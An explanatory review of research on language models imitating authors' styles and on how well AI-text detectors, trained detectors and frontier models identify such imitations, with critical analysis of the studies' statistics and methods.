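Suppose a novelist writes "She cries" where the model gives "She" a probability of 0.05 and "Tears" 0.4. Fine-tuning on this passage raises the probability of "She" and, because the probabilities add up to 1, lowers the probabilities of alternatives such as "Tears". After training on thousands of passages, the model is less likely to produce ornate sentences, even if the prompt contains no samples. Samples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so they have to overcome the default style at every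 word.

The results from AI-text detectors fit this explanation. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, and GPTZero flagged 91%. Of the 30 fine-tuned passages, Pangram flagged one (3%) and GPTZero flagged none. Pangram flagged none of the human passages.

Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that readers changed their minds because fine-tuning removed the quirks of AI writing, especially clichés. To measure clichés, they had Claude list them and kept only the phrases that two of the researchers independently agreed on. Passages with more clichés tended to get higher scores from Pangram (a correlation of 0.60), but clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between those scores and the experts' choices in the prompted condition. Pangram scored nearly all human passages close to 0 and nearly all prompted ones close to 1, so that link is nearly the same as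 the experts' preference for human writing. Most of what the experts disliked must therefore have been something other than clichés.

The two methods also differed in more than the model's weights. A fine-tuned model learned from everything the author had published, while the prompt contained only 20 passages. More samples might have helped the prompted models, although Wang and colleagues found no gain for ordinary writers from using 10 samples instead of 2. The researchers who compared the two methods also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages, and they generated a new passage if the first one left out part of the content or copied the author. They mention no such corrections for the prompted passages.

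### Why two books were nearly as good as twenty

The amount of training text ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tony Tulathimutte, who had two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. It explained only 1.5% of the variation between authors in how often readers preferred the AI's writing for its style, and 0.3% of the variation in how often they preferred it for its quality.

This result bears on what the models learn from fine-tuning. More books should help if fine-tuning mainly teaches a model an author's habits in ever finer detail. If it mainly removes the default style, a modest amount of text might be enough, because that style is the same whichever author the model is learning to imitate. The result fits the second explanation better. Researchers could test this directly by having a model trained on Jhumpa Lahiri imitate Sally Rooney. If it did nearly as well as the model trained on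 Rooney, most of the benefit would come from losing the default style.

However, the evidence that the size of the training collection doesn't matter is weak. With only 30 authors, the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point fall to a 37-point rise in style preference for ten million extra tokens. The models for four prolific authors were also trained on the text only once, while the others were trained on it three times. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train on different amounts of one author's work. Even the smallest collection was far larger than the handful of emails a private person might supply.

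Readers preferred the AI's style for 29 of the 30 authors. The exception was Tulathimutte, for whom they chose it only 18% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors’ writing styles* reported that models imitated him just as well as they did Murakami, but Murakami's figure is 76% in the current version of the paper, which draws on more readers. Tulathimutte also had the smallest collection, so collection size may matter after all, but each author's figure depends on a single AI passage, and his may just have been a poor one.

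### The cost, and what the authors conclude about copyright

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for the same length. The comparison leaves out the cost of turning separate passages into a coherent book, which could be far higher than the cost of computing. Dhillon, one of the paper's authors, said in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* that copying a writer's voice is now "easy to scale".

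When American courts decide whether copying is "fair use", which doesn't require the copyright owner's permission, one factor they consider is the effect on the market for the original work. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that imitations this cheap, if readers prefer them to expert writing, could compete with the author's own books. They conclude that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use. They think the case for fair use is stronger for general-purpose models, which have many other uses, but note that general readers already preferred the quality of what those models wrote from prompts alone. The experiment did not measure sales, and readers never had to choose between an imitation and a real book.

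### Naming a famous author

Most people who want a text in the style of Hemingway will just name him in the prompt. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested this approach with the same three models, using prompts that gave only the name and a topic. The models wrote 300 poems each in the styles of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and 3,000 tweets each in the styles of Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

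Alsadhan then trained classifiers to tell one model's imitations of one person from that person's real texts. A neural network that read the full text was right 90 to 97% of the time. A simpler classifier that used only eight measures of the text, including perplexity, reading difficulty and emotional tone, was right 84 to 96% of the time. GPT-4o's imitations were usually the hardest to identify.

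Perplexity and tone were generally the most useful of the eight measures. Obama's real tweets had a median perplexity of 64, measured with GPT-2, while the medians for the models' imitations were between 18 and 28. The imitations were also more positive, scoring 78 to 97 out of 100 for positive tone, compared with 20 for Obama's tweets. But neither pattern was as universal as Alsadhan suggests. Claude's poems had almost exactly the same median perplexity as those of Whitman and Wordsworth, and Gemini's imitations of Trump were less positive than the originals.

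The accuracy figures probably exaggerate how recognisable a single imitation is. Each classifier learned from many examples of one model imitating one person, and the models repeated themselves. Judging by the paper's counts, Obama's 3,000 tweets contain about 4,200 different words, while GPT-4o's 3,000 contain about 650. Someone who sees only one tweet can't use that repetition. The models' tweets also covered only economics and healthcare, which may have made them easier to identify if the real tweets covered more topics.

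*Beyond the surface* compared naming an author with supplying a long sample of the author's writing. GPT-4o wrote stories on nine themes found in both Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. For each theme, it wrote one story without a style request, one for each author when the prompt named the author, and one for each author after receiving 15,000 words from that author's novel. The table compares the results on two simple measures.

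| Measure | No style request | Author named | Long sample | The novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence, Hemingway | 15.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Words per sentence, Shelley | 15.0 | 17.7 | 19.8 | 41.5 |
| Different words per 1,000, Hemingway | 440 | 478 | 427 | 346 |
| Different words per 1,000, Shelley | 440 | 456 | 386 | 443 |

GPT-4o changed its sentences in the expected directions, but its imitations of Shelley still had sentences less than half as long as the real ones. Its vocabulary changed less predictably. Hemingway repeats words a great deal, yet naming him made GPT-4o's vocabulary more varied, and so less like his. The long sample partly corrected this, but it made the match worse for Shelley, whose variety of vocabulary GPT-4o had matched almost exactly by default.

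The researchers also compared how often the texts used the 1,000 most common words, and the two novels grouped together, apart from all the imitations. In another test, the stories written from samples were closer to the real authors' writing than the other stories were, but they still overlapped with GPT-4o's ordinary writing. Some of the remaining distance may come from comparing 2,000-word stories with whole novels, since a novel can stay with the same subjects, such as a boat and a fish, for a hundred pages.

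### Books the model has already seen

These experiments are a poor guide to how well a model would imitate an unknown writer, because the training data contain so much by and about famous authors. An author's books are also probably represented unevenly in the training data. HBKU, a university in Qatar, makes this point in its summary of the Hemingway and Shelley study, and adds that GPT-4o can't tell an author's essential traits from incidental quirks. Reviews and parodies may also influence the imitations. *Authorial Mimicry by Large Language Models*, an early study, found that stereotypes about an author strongly influenced the imitations, so a model asked to imitate Hemingway may write the way people think he sounds.

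Another worry is that the model may be reproducing memorized text instead of imitating a style. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the real test passages out of the fine-tuning data, but GPT-4o could have seen them in pretraining. When they checked for copying, between 0 and about 10% of each AI passage matched phrases in the author's books. Copying doesn't seem to explain readers' preferences, since the passage in the style of Ben Lerner had no matching phrases and readers still preferred its style in 94% of comparisons.

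Some similar wording also comes from the content summary. The fine-tuned model's imitation of Colson Whitehead and one of the human imitations both opened with "Valentine Farm is a delusion", as the real passage does.

Experts preferred the human writers to the prompted GPT-4o, which had the same pretraining as the fine-tuned copies. So pretraining on an author's books is not enough by itself to match the human writers. It could still have made the fine-tuning more effective, if fine-tuning brought out knowledge of the author that the model rarely used before. A better test would use novelists whose first books appeared after the model's training data ended.

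### Objections to the preference result

One objection is that 450 words is very short, while a novelist has to sustain a voice, a plot and consistent characters over hundreds of pages. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a passage of this length isolates voice and quality, and that people can already assemble longer works from such pieces. They accept that the models they tested could not write a good novel unaided, though they expect later ones to. Their reply is reasonable for voice, but a mannerism that is charming in a short passage may become tiresome when repeated over many pages, and only a test with longer texts would reveal that.

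Readers also judged only which of two imitations was closer to the author's writing, not whether the author could have written either. The closer one may still be a long way off, and an authorship verification program might reject both. The AI passages were compared with imitations by creative writing students, not with the author's own writing, so the result does not mean that readers prefer AI to Han Kang. The student imitating her had read 20 of her passages, some of which may have been new to the student. A writer who knew all her books, as the fine-tuned model in a sense did, would have been harder to beat.

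Because readers judged the passages blind, the study also doesn't show whether they would still choose the AI passage if they knew an AI had written it. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a low price might attract buyers even if an AI label put some of them off.

The three models are also old, all dating from 2024. Later versions of the paper added general readers but no newer models. They cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones, which is close to the prompted models' 57% for quality among general readers.

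The prompting results are the most likely to be out of date. Newer models had mixed results imitating ordinary people's writing, so it is hard to guess how well they would imitate a novelist when given 20 passages. Better results from prompting would reduce the advantage of fine-tuning, but would not change the finding that a fine-tuned model from 2024 could already beat trained writers at short imitations.

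## Statistical detectors tested on imitations of novelists and bloggers

When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on novelists' books, two commercial detectors missed nearly all of the resulting passages. Those detectors learn cues from labelled examples, so it is hard to tell why they miss a text. Training-free detectors are easier to study because each calculates a known statistic. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on imitations of novelists and bloggers. Several did worse than guessing, and on one set of imitations the best-known detector gave the human text the higher score 91% of the time.

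### The two halves of StyloBench

Gao and colleagues call their test StyloBench. For the literary half, they cut books by Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Fyodor Dostoyevsky, Plato, Bernard Shaw, Jonathan Swift and Mark Twain into segments of 512 tokens. They then continued the pretraining of three fairly small base models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4) on one author's prose at a time. Each model then wrote continuations of 1,000 unseen segments per author, given the first 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) of each. The test is in English, so the style of Dostoyevsky and Plato is partly their translators'.

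The blog half of the test used only prompting. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B each received one to three posts by a blogger and the first 30 tokens of another post, which they had to continue in the blogger's style. The human posts date from 2004, so no language model could have written them.

As a baseline, Gao and colleagues used M4, an earlier collection of ordinary AI and human text that includes encyclopedia articles, how-to guides and research abstracts. Its AI texts come from ChatGPT and three other older models.

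The two halves of StyloBench differ in genre, model type and size, and method of imitation. Any of these could explain a difference in results between the halves.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detector in the test, Log-Likelihood, averages the log probabilities that a language model gives to a text's tokens. It measures the same thing as perplexity but on a reversed scale, so a high value means predictable text and counts as a sign of AI writing. Companies rarely reveal their models' full probabilities, so the scoring model is usually a stand-in for the model that may have written the text. Gao and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

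Log-Likelihood has trouble with subjects that are predictable in themselves. A standard contract is easy to predict even if a lawyer wrote every word. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each token with the others that could have stood in its place:

score = (log P(text) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability after replacing every token with a random draw from the scoring model's predictions for that position.

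*Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to models that reveal only some of their probabilities, gives the example of the word after "President": "Joe" has a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. With simpler, invented numbers, suppose "Joe" has a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Their logarithms to base 2 are −1, −2 and −2, which gives an expected value of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For a text with 100 choices like this, μ is −150 and σ is 5, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of choices. The score then depends on how often the writer picks the likeliest word:

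| Likeliest word chosen | log P(text) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | −150 | 0 |
| 65 times | −135 | 3 |
| 40 times | −160 | −2 |

Bao and colleagues found that human texts score around 0 and AI texts around 3. They attribute this to people choosing words to express a meaning, whereas models favour words that are likely in general. The detector caught 80% of ChatGPT's texts and flagged 1% of human ones.

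The last row shows how the method can fail. If a model's imitations score −2 and human texts score 0, the detector ranks the human texts as more AI-like, and its AUROC falls below 50%.

The other five detectors use the same probabilities differently. LogRank uses each token's position in the list of likely tokens, and Detect-LRR combines that with the likelihood. Entropy measures how uncertain the scoring model is at each point, regardless of which token comes next. Lastde measures how much the probabilities vary along the text, and Lastde++ adds a comparison with alternative tokens.

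### The scores by generator

The table gives the AUROC of three detectors and the average of all seven.

| Text | Generator | Log-Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ChatGPT | 94% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Ordinary | Cohere | 93% | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Ordinary | text-davinci-003 | 73% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| Ordinary | BLOOMz | 60% | 55% | 88% | 68% |
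| Blogs, prompted | Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Blogs, prompted | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 85% | 69% | 69% |
| Blogs, prompted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 89% | 51% | 69% |
| Blogs, prompted | GPT-4o | 42% | 58% | 7% | 40% |
| Novelists, further training | Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 33% | 70% | 49% |
| Novelists, further training | Phi-4 | 31% | 18% | 66% | 41% |
| Novelists, further training | Qwen3-4B | 9% | 9% | 63% | 32% |

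Prompting models with a style demonstration had no consistent effect on detection. Fast-DetectGPT recognised Qwen2.5-72B's blog imitations as well as it recognised ordinary ChatGPT text, but it did little better than guessing on GPT-4o's. A style demonstration alone is therefore not enough to defeat this detector.

Only Qwen3-4B, which was further trained on the authors' books, averaged below 35%. The prompted models all averaged higher, although GPT-4o's blog posts reversed some individual detectors, such as Lastde (7%) and Detect-LRR (20%). *When Detection Fails* (2025) also found a difference between prompting and training. People told human tweets from AI tweets with 61% accuracy when the AI tweets came from an ordinary model, and 54% when they came from a fine-tuned one.

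The Entropy detector also reversed, although its AUROC rose from 26–41% on ordinary text to 52–76% on the novelists. Gao and colleagues treated high entropy as a sign of AI writing, so these scores mean that high entropy indicated human writing on ordinary text and AI writing on the novelists. The contrast between the two collections is even greater without Entropy. The other six detectors scored below 50% in 90 of 126 literary tests, each covering one model's imitations of one author, compared with 10 of 120 tests on ordinary text.

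The results were by far the most extreme for Austen. On Llama's imitations, Fast-DetectGPT scored 8% for Austen but 44% for both Dostoyevsky and Shaw. Lastde reversed only for Austen and scored between 60% and 87% for every other author and model.

Even the better scores in the table may have little practical use. *ARB* (2026), a test that compares human texts with matched AI versions, found that detectors can keep a reasonable AUROC while catching almost no AI texts at a cutoff that flags only 1% of human texts. Gao and colleagues report only AUROC, so a teacher who can't risk false accusations can't tell from their results how many of Claude's imitations Fast-DetectGPT would catch at such a cutoff.

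### Features that change sign

Gao and colleagues call their explanation the *feature-inversion trap*. Human writing is usually more varied than AI writing, so a detector can use low variety as a sign of AI. But if a model's imitations of a distinctive author are more varied than the author's own prose, the detector will rate the author's prose as more likely to be AI-written than the imitations.

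They found this pattern when they compared news articles with excerpts from Austen. To measure variety, they used a language model to turn each token into a point in space and estimated how many dimensions the points filled. The human news articles scored 10.0 and the AI versions 6.6, but Austen scored 12.0 and Phi-4's imitations of her 13.1. On a similar measure for whole sentences, which is higher when a text jumps between subjects, the AI text also scored lower than the human text for news (3.3 against 5.3) but higher for Austen (5.4 against 4.4).

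To search for such features without having to guess them in advance, Gao and colleagues used the *activations* of GPT-2, which are the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes a text. These turn each text into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. For a pair of ordinary texts and a pair of stylised ones, they subtracted the human vector from the AI vector:

- v_G = AI − human, for ordinary ("general") writing
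- v_S = AI − human, for stylised writing

Now take a direction w, which is a vector of length 1. The number wᵀv_G is how much higher the AI text is than the human text along w in ordinary writing, and wᵀv_S is the same for stylised writing. If the difference flips, one number is positive and the other negative, so their product is negative. The direction that flips most is the one that makes this product as low as possible:

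(wᵀv_G)(wᵀv_S) = wᵀ(v_G v_Sᵀ)w = wᵀ[½(v_G v_Sᵀ + v_S v_Gᵀ)]w

The two factors give the same product in either order, so the last step can average the two orders without changing the value. This averaging makes the matrix in square brackets symmetric. Summing these matrices over many sets of four texts gives a symmetric matrix A, and the task is to find the w that minimises wᵀAw.

A symmetric matrix A has a set of perpendicular directions, its *eigenvectors*, along which it only multiplies a vector by a number, the *eigenvalue*. Any w of length 1 is a mixture of eigenvectors, and wᵀAw is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't be lower than the smallest one. The minimum is therefore the smallest eigenvalue, reached when w points along the matching eigenvector.

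Here is an example with two features and one set of texts. Let v_G = (1, 1), so the AI text is higher on both features in ordinary writing, and v_S = (1, −1), so it is lower on the second feature in stylised writing. Then:

v_G v_Sᵀ = [[1, −1], [1, −1]] and v_S v_Gᵀ = [[1, 1], [−1, −1]]

A = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], or diag(1, −1)

The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the eigenvector for −1 is (0, 1), which is the second feature. The AI text is 1 higher on this feature in ordinary writing and 1 lower in stylised writing. The difference also changes sign along a mixed direction such as (0.6, 0.8), but less strongly, with a product of −0.28.

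However, the method will find a flipped direction in almost any data, because two difference vectors always produce a negative eigenvalue unless they point in exactly the same direction. Suppose v_G = (3, 1) and v_S = (1, 3), so the AI text is higher on both features in both kinds of writing. Then A is [[3, 5], [5, 3]], with eigenvalues 8 and −2. The eigenvector for −2 is the first feature minus the second (scaled to length 1). This direction flips even though neither feature does. Finding a flipped direction is therefore not evidence that it is related to the detectors' errors, and Gao and colleagues ran further tests to establish the connection.

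### Linking the flipped direction to the detectors

They divided M4 and StyloBench into 45 subsets and compared the AI–human difference along w with each detector's AUROC. For six detectors the correlation was between −0.77 and −1, and for Entropy it was about 0.6. (The signs are the opposite of what the paper's description of w implies, but an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so only the strength matters.)

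The correlations within M4 alone were weaker. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversal on stylised text differs from the usual difficulty detectors have with a new kind of text. It could also mean that the overall correlation comes mainly from the gap between the ordinary texts and the literary ones. Any feature that differs between the two groups would then correlate with the detectors' scores.

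Gao and colleagues got more convincing evidence by shuffling the tokens of each text to destroy its meaning, then sorting the results along w. Every detector except Entropy gave higher scores to texts at one end, with average AUROCs above 60%. When they sorted the texts at random, or along a direction perpendicular to w, the averages stayed between 40 and 60%. This suggests that these detectors respond to something that w measures.

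The direction was also fairly stable. Across 100 repetitions with different samples, the flipped directions had an average similarity of 0.55, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was only 0.16 for the directions that best separated human from AI text.

### Whether distinctive style is the cause

These tests suggest that the detectors reverse when AI text is less predictable than the human text it is compared with. They are much weaker evidence that a distinctive style makes the AI text less predictable, because several other things could have the same effect.

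One is the use of base models for the literary half. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial detectors rated text from base models as far more human than text from instruction-tuned ones. But when Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on text from five older models without instruction tuning, it averaged an AUROC of 97%, even when models other than the source did the scoring. Gao and colleagues could have settled this by testing their three models before the further training, but they report no such comparison.

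GPT-J may also have seen the novels in training, which would make them easier to predict. That would raise the score of Austen's own writing and make it look more like AI text, without affecting new imitations. It might also help explain why her results are so extreme, though Dickens and Twain are also well known.

The imitations may be unpredictable simply because small models write incoherently. In one of the paper's examples, Llama continues a passage from Austen's *Northanger Abbey* about the heroine's education. Within a few lines it introduces an Ellen, an Elizabeth and a Miss Crawford, and it describes a look as "meekness, submitting, shy distrust, penetrating curiosity, but yet grudging invitation". A reader would probably notice the problem, but a likelihood detector scores both incoherent and inventive text as unpredictable. The literary examples, human and AI, are also missing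 most of their full stops. If the test texts are too, the sentence measure is unreliable, because the researchers used punctuation to find where sentences end.

GPT-4o's blog posts cast doubt on the idea that good imitation causes reversal. They produced the lowest scores of any prompted model, but the one the paper gives as an example is full of GPT-4o's default style. The real blogger writes plainly about being afraid to leave home. In GPT-4o's version, words "swirl around like leaves caught in an autumn breeze" and life is an "intricate tapestry". Reinhart and colleagues had listed "tapestry" among the words GPT-4o overuses. This is only one post, and the paper reports no measure of how closely any of the imitations matched their authors. But it shows how a person can easily recognise a text as AI-written even though GPT-J assigns it a low probability.

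Reversals also occur without imitation. In M4, Log-Likelihood scored 22% on research abstracts by text-davinci-003. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) reports that randomly changing some of the tokens in AI texts reduced a detector based on token ranks from 95% to 7%, and one based on likelihood from 87% to 43%. Such changes make a text less predictable without giving it any author's style. Clipping the scores brought the rank detector back up to 55%.

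A distinctive style is therefore probably one of several causes. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to have the same models write on the same subjects with and without the style request.

### StyloCheck's predictions

Gao and colleagues also wanted to predict which detectors would fail on stylised text without testing them on it. Their method, StyloCheck, starts with two human-written texts, one ordinary and one literary. It makes 800 versions of each by shuffling the tokens to different degrees, then keeps the 50 versions highest along w and the 50 lowest. A detector that separates these two groups in the usual direction depends on the flipped feature, so it should do worse on stylised text. A detector whose AUROC on the two groups is below 50% should improve, and one near 50% should stay about the same.

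The versions differ in how thoroughly their tokens are shuffled, so StyloCheck may largely measure how strongly a detector reacts to disordered text. It would still be useful if it predicted detector failure, and the paper's abstract reports a correlation of 85% between its predictions and the actual changes in AUROC.

The full text doesn't support this figure. The introduction makes two inconsistent claims, that the correlation exceeds 0.7 in 90% of cases and that it "consistently stays above 0.85". In the results section, it exceeds 0.5 in 90% of runs and 0.7 in 78%. According to an appendix, the average levels off at about 0.8 as the number of shuffled test sets grows to ten, and using fewer sets increases the risk of predicting the wrong direction.

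Even a correlation of 0.85 would mean little, because it covers only seven detectors, one of which is very different from the rest. Between M4 and the literary texts, Entropy's average AUROC rose by 26 points, while the other six detectors' averages fell by 26 to 64. A rule that gave those six the same score, and Entropy a lower one, would have a correlation of about 0.92 with these changes. It would predict which detector improves, but not which of the other six falls most.

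Lastde's results show why a single ranking of detectors may not work. Of the six detectors that got worse on the imitations of novelists, Lastde lost the least, but it scored lowest of all seven on GPT-4o's blog posts, so a method that correctly rated it as fairly safe for the first would have been badly wrong about the second.

### Trained detectors and reversed verdicts

In the paper's appendix, Gao and colleagues test whether detectors trained on labelled texts avoid the problem. A version of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on M4 had an AUROC of 99.9% on M4 but only 53% on the novelists and 65% on the blogs. Its performance mostly fell to the level of guessing instead of reversing. When it was trained on some of the literary texts, it reached 99.96% on the rest, so a detector trained on similar imitations could easily tell them from the originals. The gain did not carry over to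 the blogs, where it scored 68%, or 72% when trained on both M4 and the novelists. Another trained detector, DeTeCtive, also did poorly on the blogs, but its results on the novelists are unclear because the summary gives an average of 54% while the detailed figures average 69%.

Fast-DetectGPT ranks 9% of pairs correctly when the AI texts are Qwen3-4B's imitations. Reversing its verdicts would raise this to 91%, but it would not help a publisher who receives a mixture of AI texts. Suppose half are ordinary ChatGPT text, on which the detector's AUROC is 99%, and half are imitations, on which it is 9%. If both halves are compared with the same human texts, the overall AUROC is the average, 54%, and reversing every verdict would lower it to 46%. To reverse only the verdicts on imitations, the publisher would have to know which texts came from a model trained to imitate an author, and would then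 not need a detector.

The direction also depends on the model, so knowing the genre isn't enough either. On the same kind of blog post, Lastde was right 93% of the time about Qwen2.5-72B and 7% of the time about GPT-4o. A user could test the detector on labelled examples to find out which direction applies, but could also use those examples to train a detector, as Gao and colleagues did with RoBERTa.

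They suggest that training-free detectors should look for more stable traits of human writing. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, take a related approach, but their system needs training. One part of the system learns to reconstruct a human text from an AI paraphrase. Another part supplies the meaning, so the first has to learn what the paraphrase lost, which is mostly style. A version that needs no examples from the setting where it will be used was competitive with fully trained classifiers on familiar kinds of text, and was better at detecting text from models it had not seen.

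The models in StyloBench date from 2024 and 2025, but some evidence suggests that style features can also identify newer ones. Maier and colleagues trained a simple classifier on LUAR's style measurements, and it separated AI text from human text with an AUROC of 93 to 100%, including imitations by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The classifier could detect GPT-5.5's texts mostly because they differed in length from the human ones, but it detected Opus's texts by a real difference in style.

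## Trained detectors and frontier models as judges of who wrote a text

How well a trained detector handles text written in a requested style depends heavily on its training data. Gao and colleagues' RoBERTa detector, for example, reliably recognised imitations of novelists only after training on some of them. Researchers have tested this with their own small detectors and with commercial products. In 2026 the most capable general-purpose models, often called *frontier models*, also became good enough at judging who wrote a text to compete with both.

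### Learning from one kind of prompt and meeting another

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) tests how well a detector trained on AI text from one kind of prompt works on text from another. The dataset includes 3,000 human texts of each of four kinds: research abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Each of seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, wrote a counterpart to every human text with each of six prompting methods, for a total of 504,000 AI texts.

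Two of the six methods were style demonstrations. The three-shot prompt contained three human texts of the right kind as examples, with no instruction about style. The "style" prompt contained one human text and an instruction to copy its style but not its subject. Neither prompt targeted a particular person's style, because the samples came from whoever had written for the collection. The other four methods were a zero-shot prompt, two prompts with instructions to work step by step, and one with instructions for the model to criticise and revise its own draft.

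Xia and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as detectors, separately for each combination of prompt, model and kind of text. Most detectors scored above 95% on new texts from the combination they were trained on. Humans wrote half the test texts, so guessing would score 50%.

Detectors lost the most accuracy when they were trained on three-shot texts and tested on texts from other prompts, or the reverse, with average accuracies between 80 and 89%. The style prompt had much less effect, even though only the style prompt explicitly asked for imitation. It also had fewer samples, so the experiment can't show whether the number of samples or the form of the prompt caused the difference.

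Detectors sometimes failed even on the kind of text they were trained on. On Llama's three-shot news articles, detectors trained on exactly this kind of text were right only 78 to 79% of the time, compared with 99% or more on its zero-shot articles. The smallest Qwen model's news articles remained almost perfectly detectable with the same three-shot method. As with the statistical detectors, the effect of a style demonstration depended heavily on the model. Each of these detectors was trained on only about 1,500 human and 1,500 AI texts, so training on more texts might have improved accuracy on Llama's articles.

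### What the linguistic features explain

Xia and colleagues looked for the cause in 80 features of the texts, such as tense, pronouns and sentence length. For each feature, they subtracted the gap between human and AI texts in the test data from the gap in the training data. They checked whether this difference correlated with accuracy.

Across all models and kinds of text, the feature that best explained failures between prompts was the present tense for RoBERTa, with a correlation of only 0.12, which accounts for just over 1% of the variation in accuracy. For DeBERTa it was the passive voice, at 0.11. Correlations were higher when the model changed instead of the prompt, reaching 0.42 for the past tense. They were also higher within some single combinations of model and kind of text. On Llama's product reviews, for example, the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with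 accuracy across prompts. However, that feature was the best of 80 tested on only 36 accuracy scores, and picking the best this way exaggerates how much a feature explains.

The weak overall result may come from the method. The shift, as the paper defines it, can be positive or negative. Suppose the human–AI gap in some feature is 3 for zero-shot texts and 1 for three-shot texts:

| Detector learned from | Tested on | Shift | Accuracy |
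|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Zero-shot | 0 | 99% |
| Three-shot | Three-shot | 0 | 99% |
| Zero-shot | Three-shot | +2 | 85% |
| Three-shot | Zero-shot | −2 | 85% |

In this invented example, the size of the shift predicts accuracy perfectly, but the correlation between the two columns is zero because accuracy is equally low at both ends. Three-shot texts were hard in both directions, so much of their effect would cancel out in the same way. Xia and colleagues also tried rank correlations, which have the same problem. Correlating accuracy with the absolute size of the shift would be a fairer test of whether these features explain the failures.

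### Contests between detectors and disguised texts

Developers who prepare a detector for a fixed test can't prepare it for every way of disguising a text. PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, addresses this with a contest called "Voight-Kampff". In 2025, some participants built detectors while others, from a partner project called ELOQUENT, supplied AI texts altered to defeat them. The builders didn't know in advance what the alterations would be. The 2026 contest continues this approach, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026). The overview gives no detection scores, so it doesn't show how well the entries handled texts that mimic a human author.

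The research organisation Epoch AI tested commercial detectors on such texts, in the versions available in June 2026. It collected five pre-2022 passages by each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received an author's five passages and wrote a new one in the same style. Each model then wrote about the same topic from a prompt of a few words, with no style request. The model and topic stayed the same, so comparing the two texts shows the effect of the style demonstration.

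| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

All three detectors caught nearly all the plain AI text. They missed far more of the imitations but still caught most of them. The figures count a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, since no passage was part human and part AI. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

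The results for scientific writing matter most in practice, because universities and journals are among the most likely users of detectors. Genre alone can't explain these results, since the detectors caught at least 99% of the plain scientific passages. One possible explanation is that human scientific prose already shares some features with models' default style, such as heavy use of nouns, so a model has less to change to bring its text within the human range. Epoch AI did not test this. The results also varied by model. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only 4 of Claude's.

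A low rate of false accusations doesn't show how often a detector misses AI text in this way. The Decoder presented these results alongside an earlier Authors Guild test that had found Pangram and Originality.ai reliable on human texts. In Epoch AI's test, however, Originality.ai flagged 16 of the 165 human fiction passages.

### Frontier models as detectors

Until recently, chatbots were poor at judging whether an AI had written a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that this had changed by late 2026. They gave each model one text and a single prompt, with no examples, tools or web access, and asked it to estimate separately how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from AI. "Ideas" here means the choice of what to say, such as the claims, events and organisation.

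They ran ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, which include student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction. To track progress over time, they ran 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 on a sample of 860 documents. The table shows how often three of the ten models and the latest version of Pangram correctly identified the source of the prose in the full set.

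| Documents | Number | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Pangram 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 50 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Fully AI | 16,149 | 97.3% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 8,539 | 81.3% | 82.4% | 83.3% | not scored |

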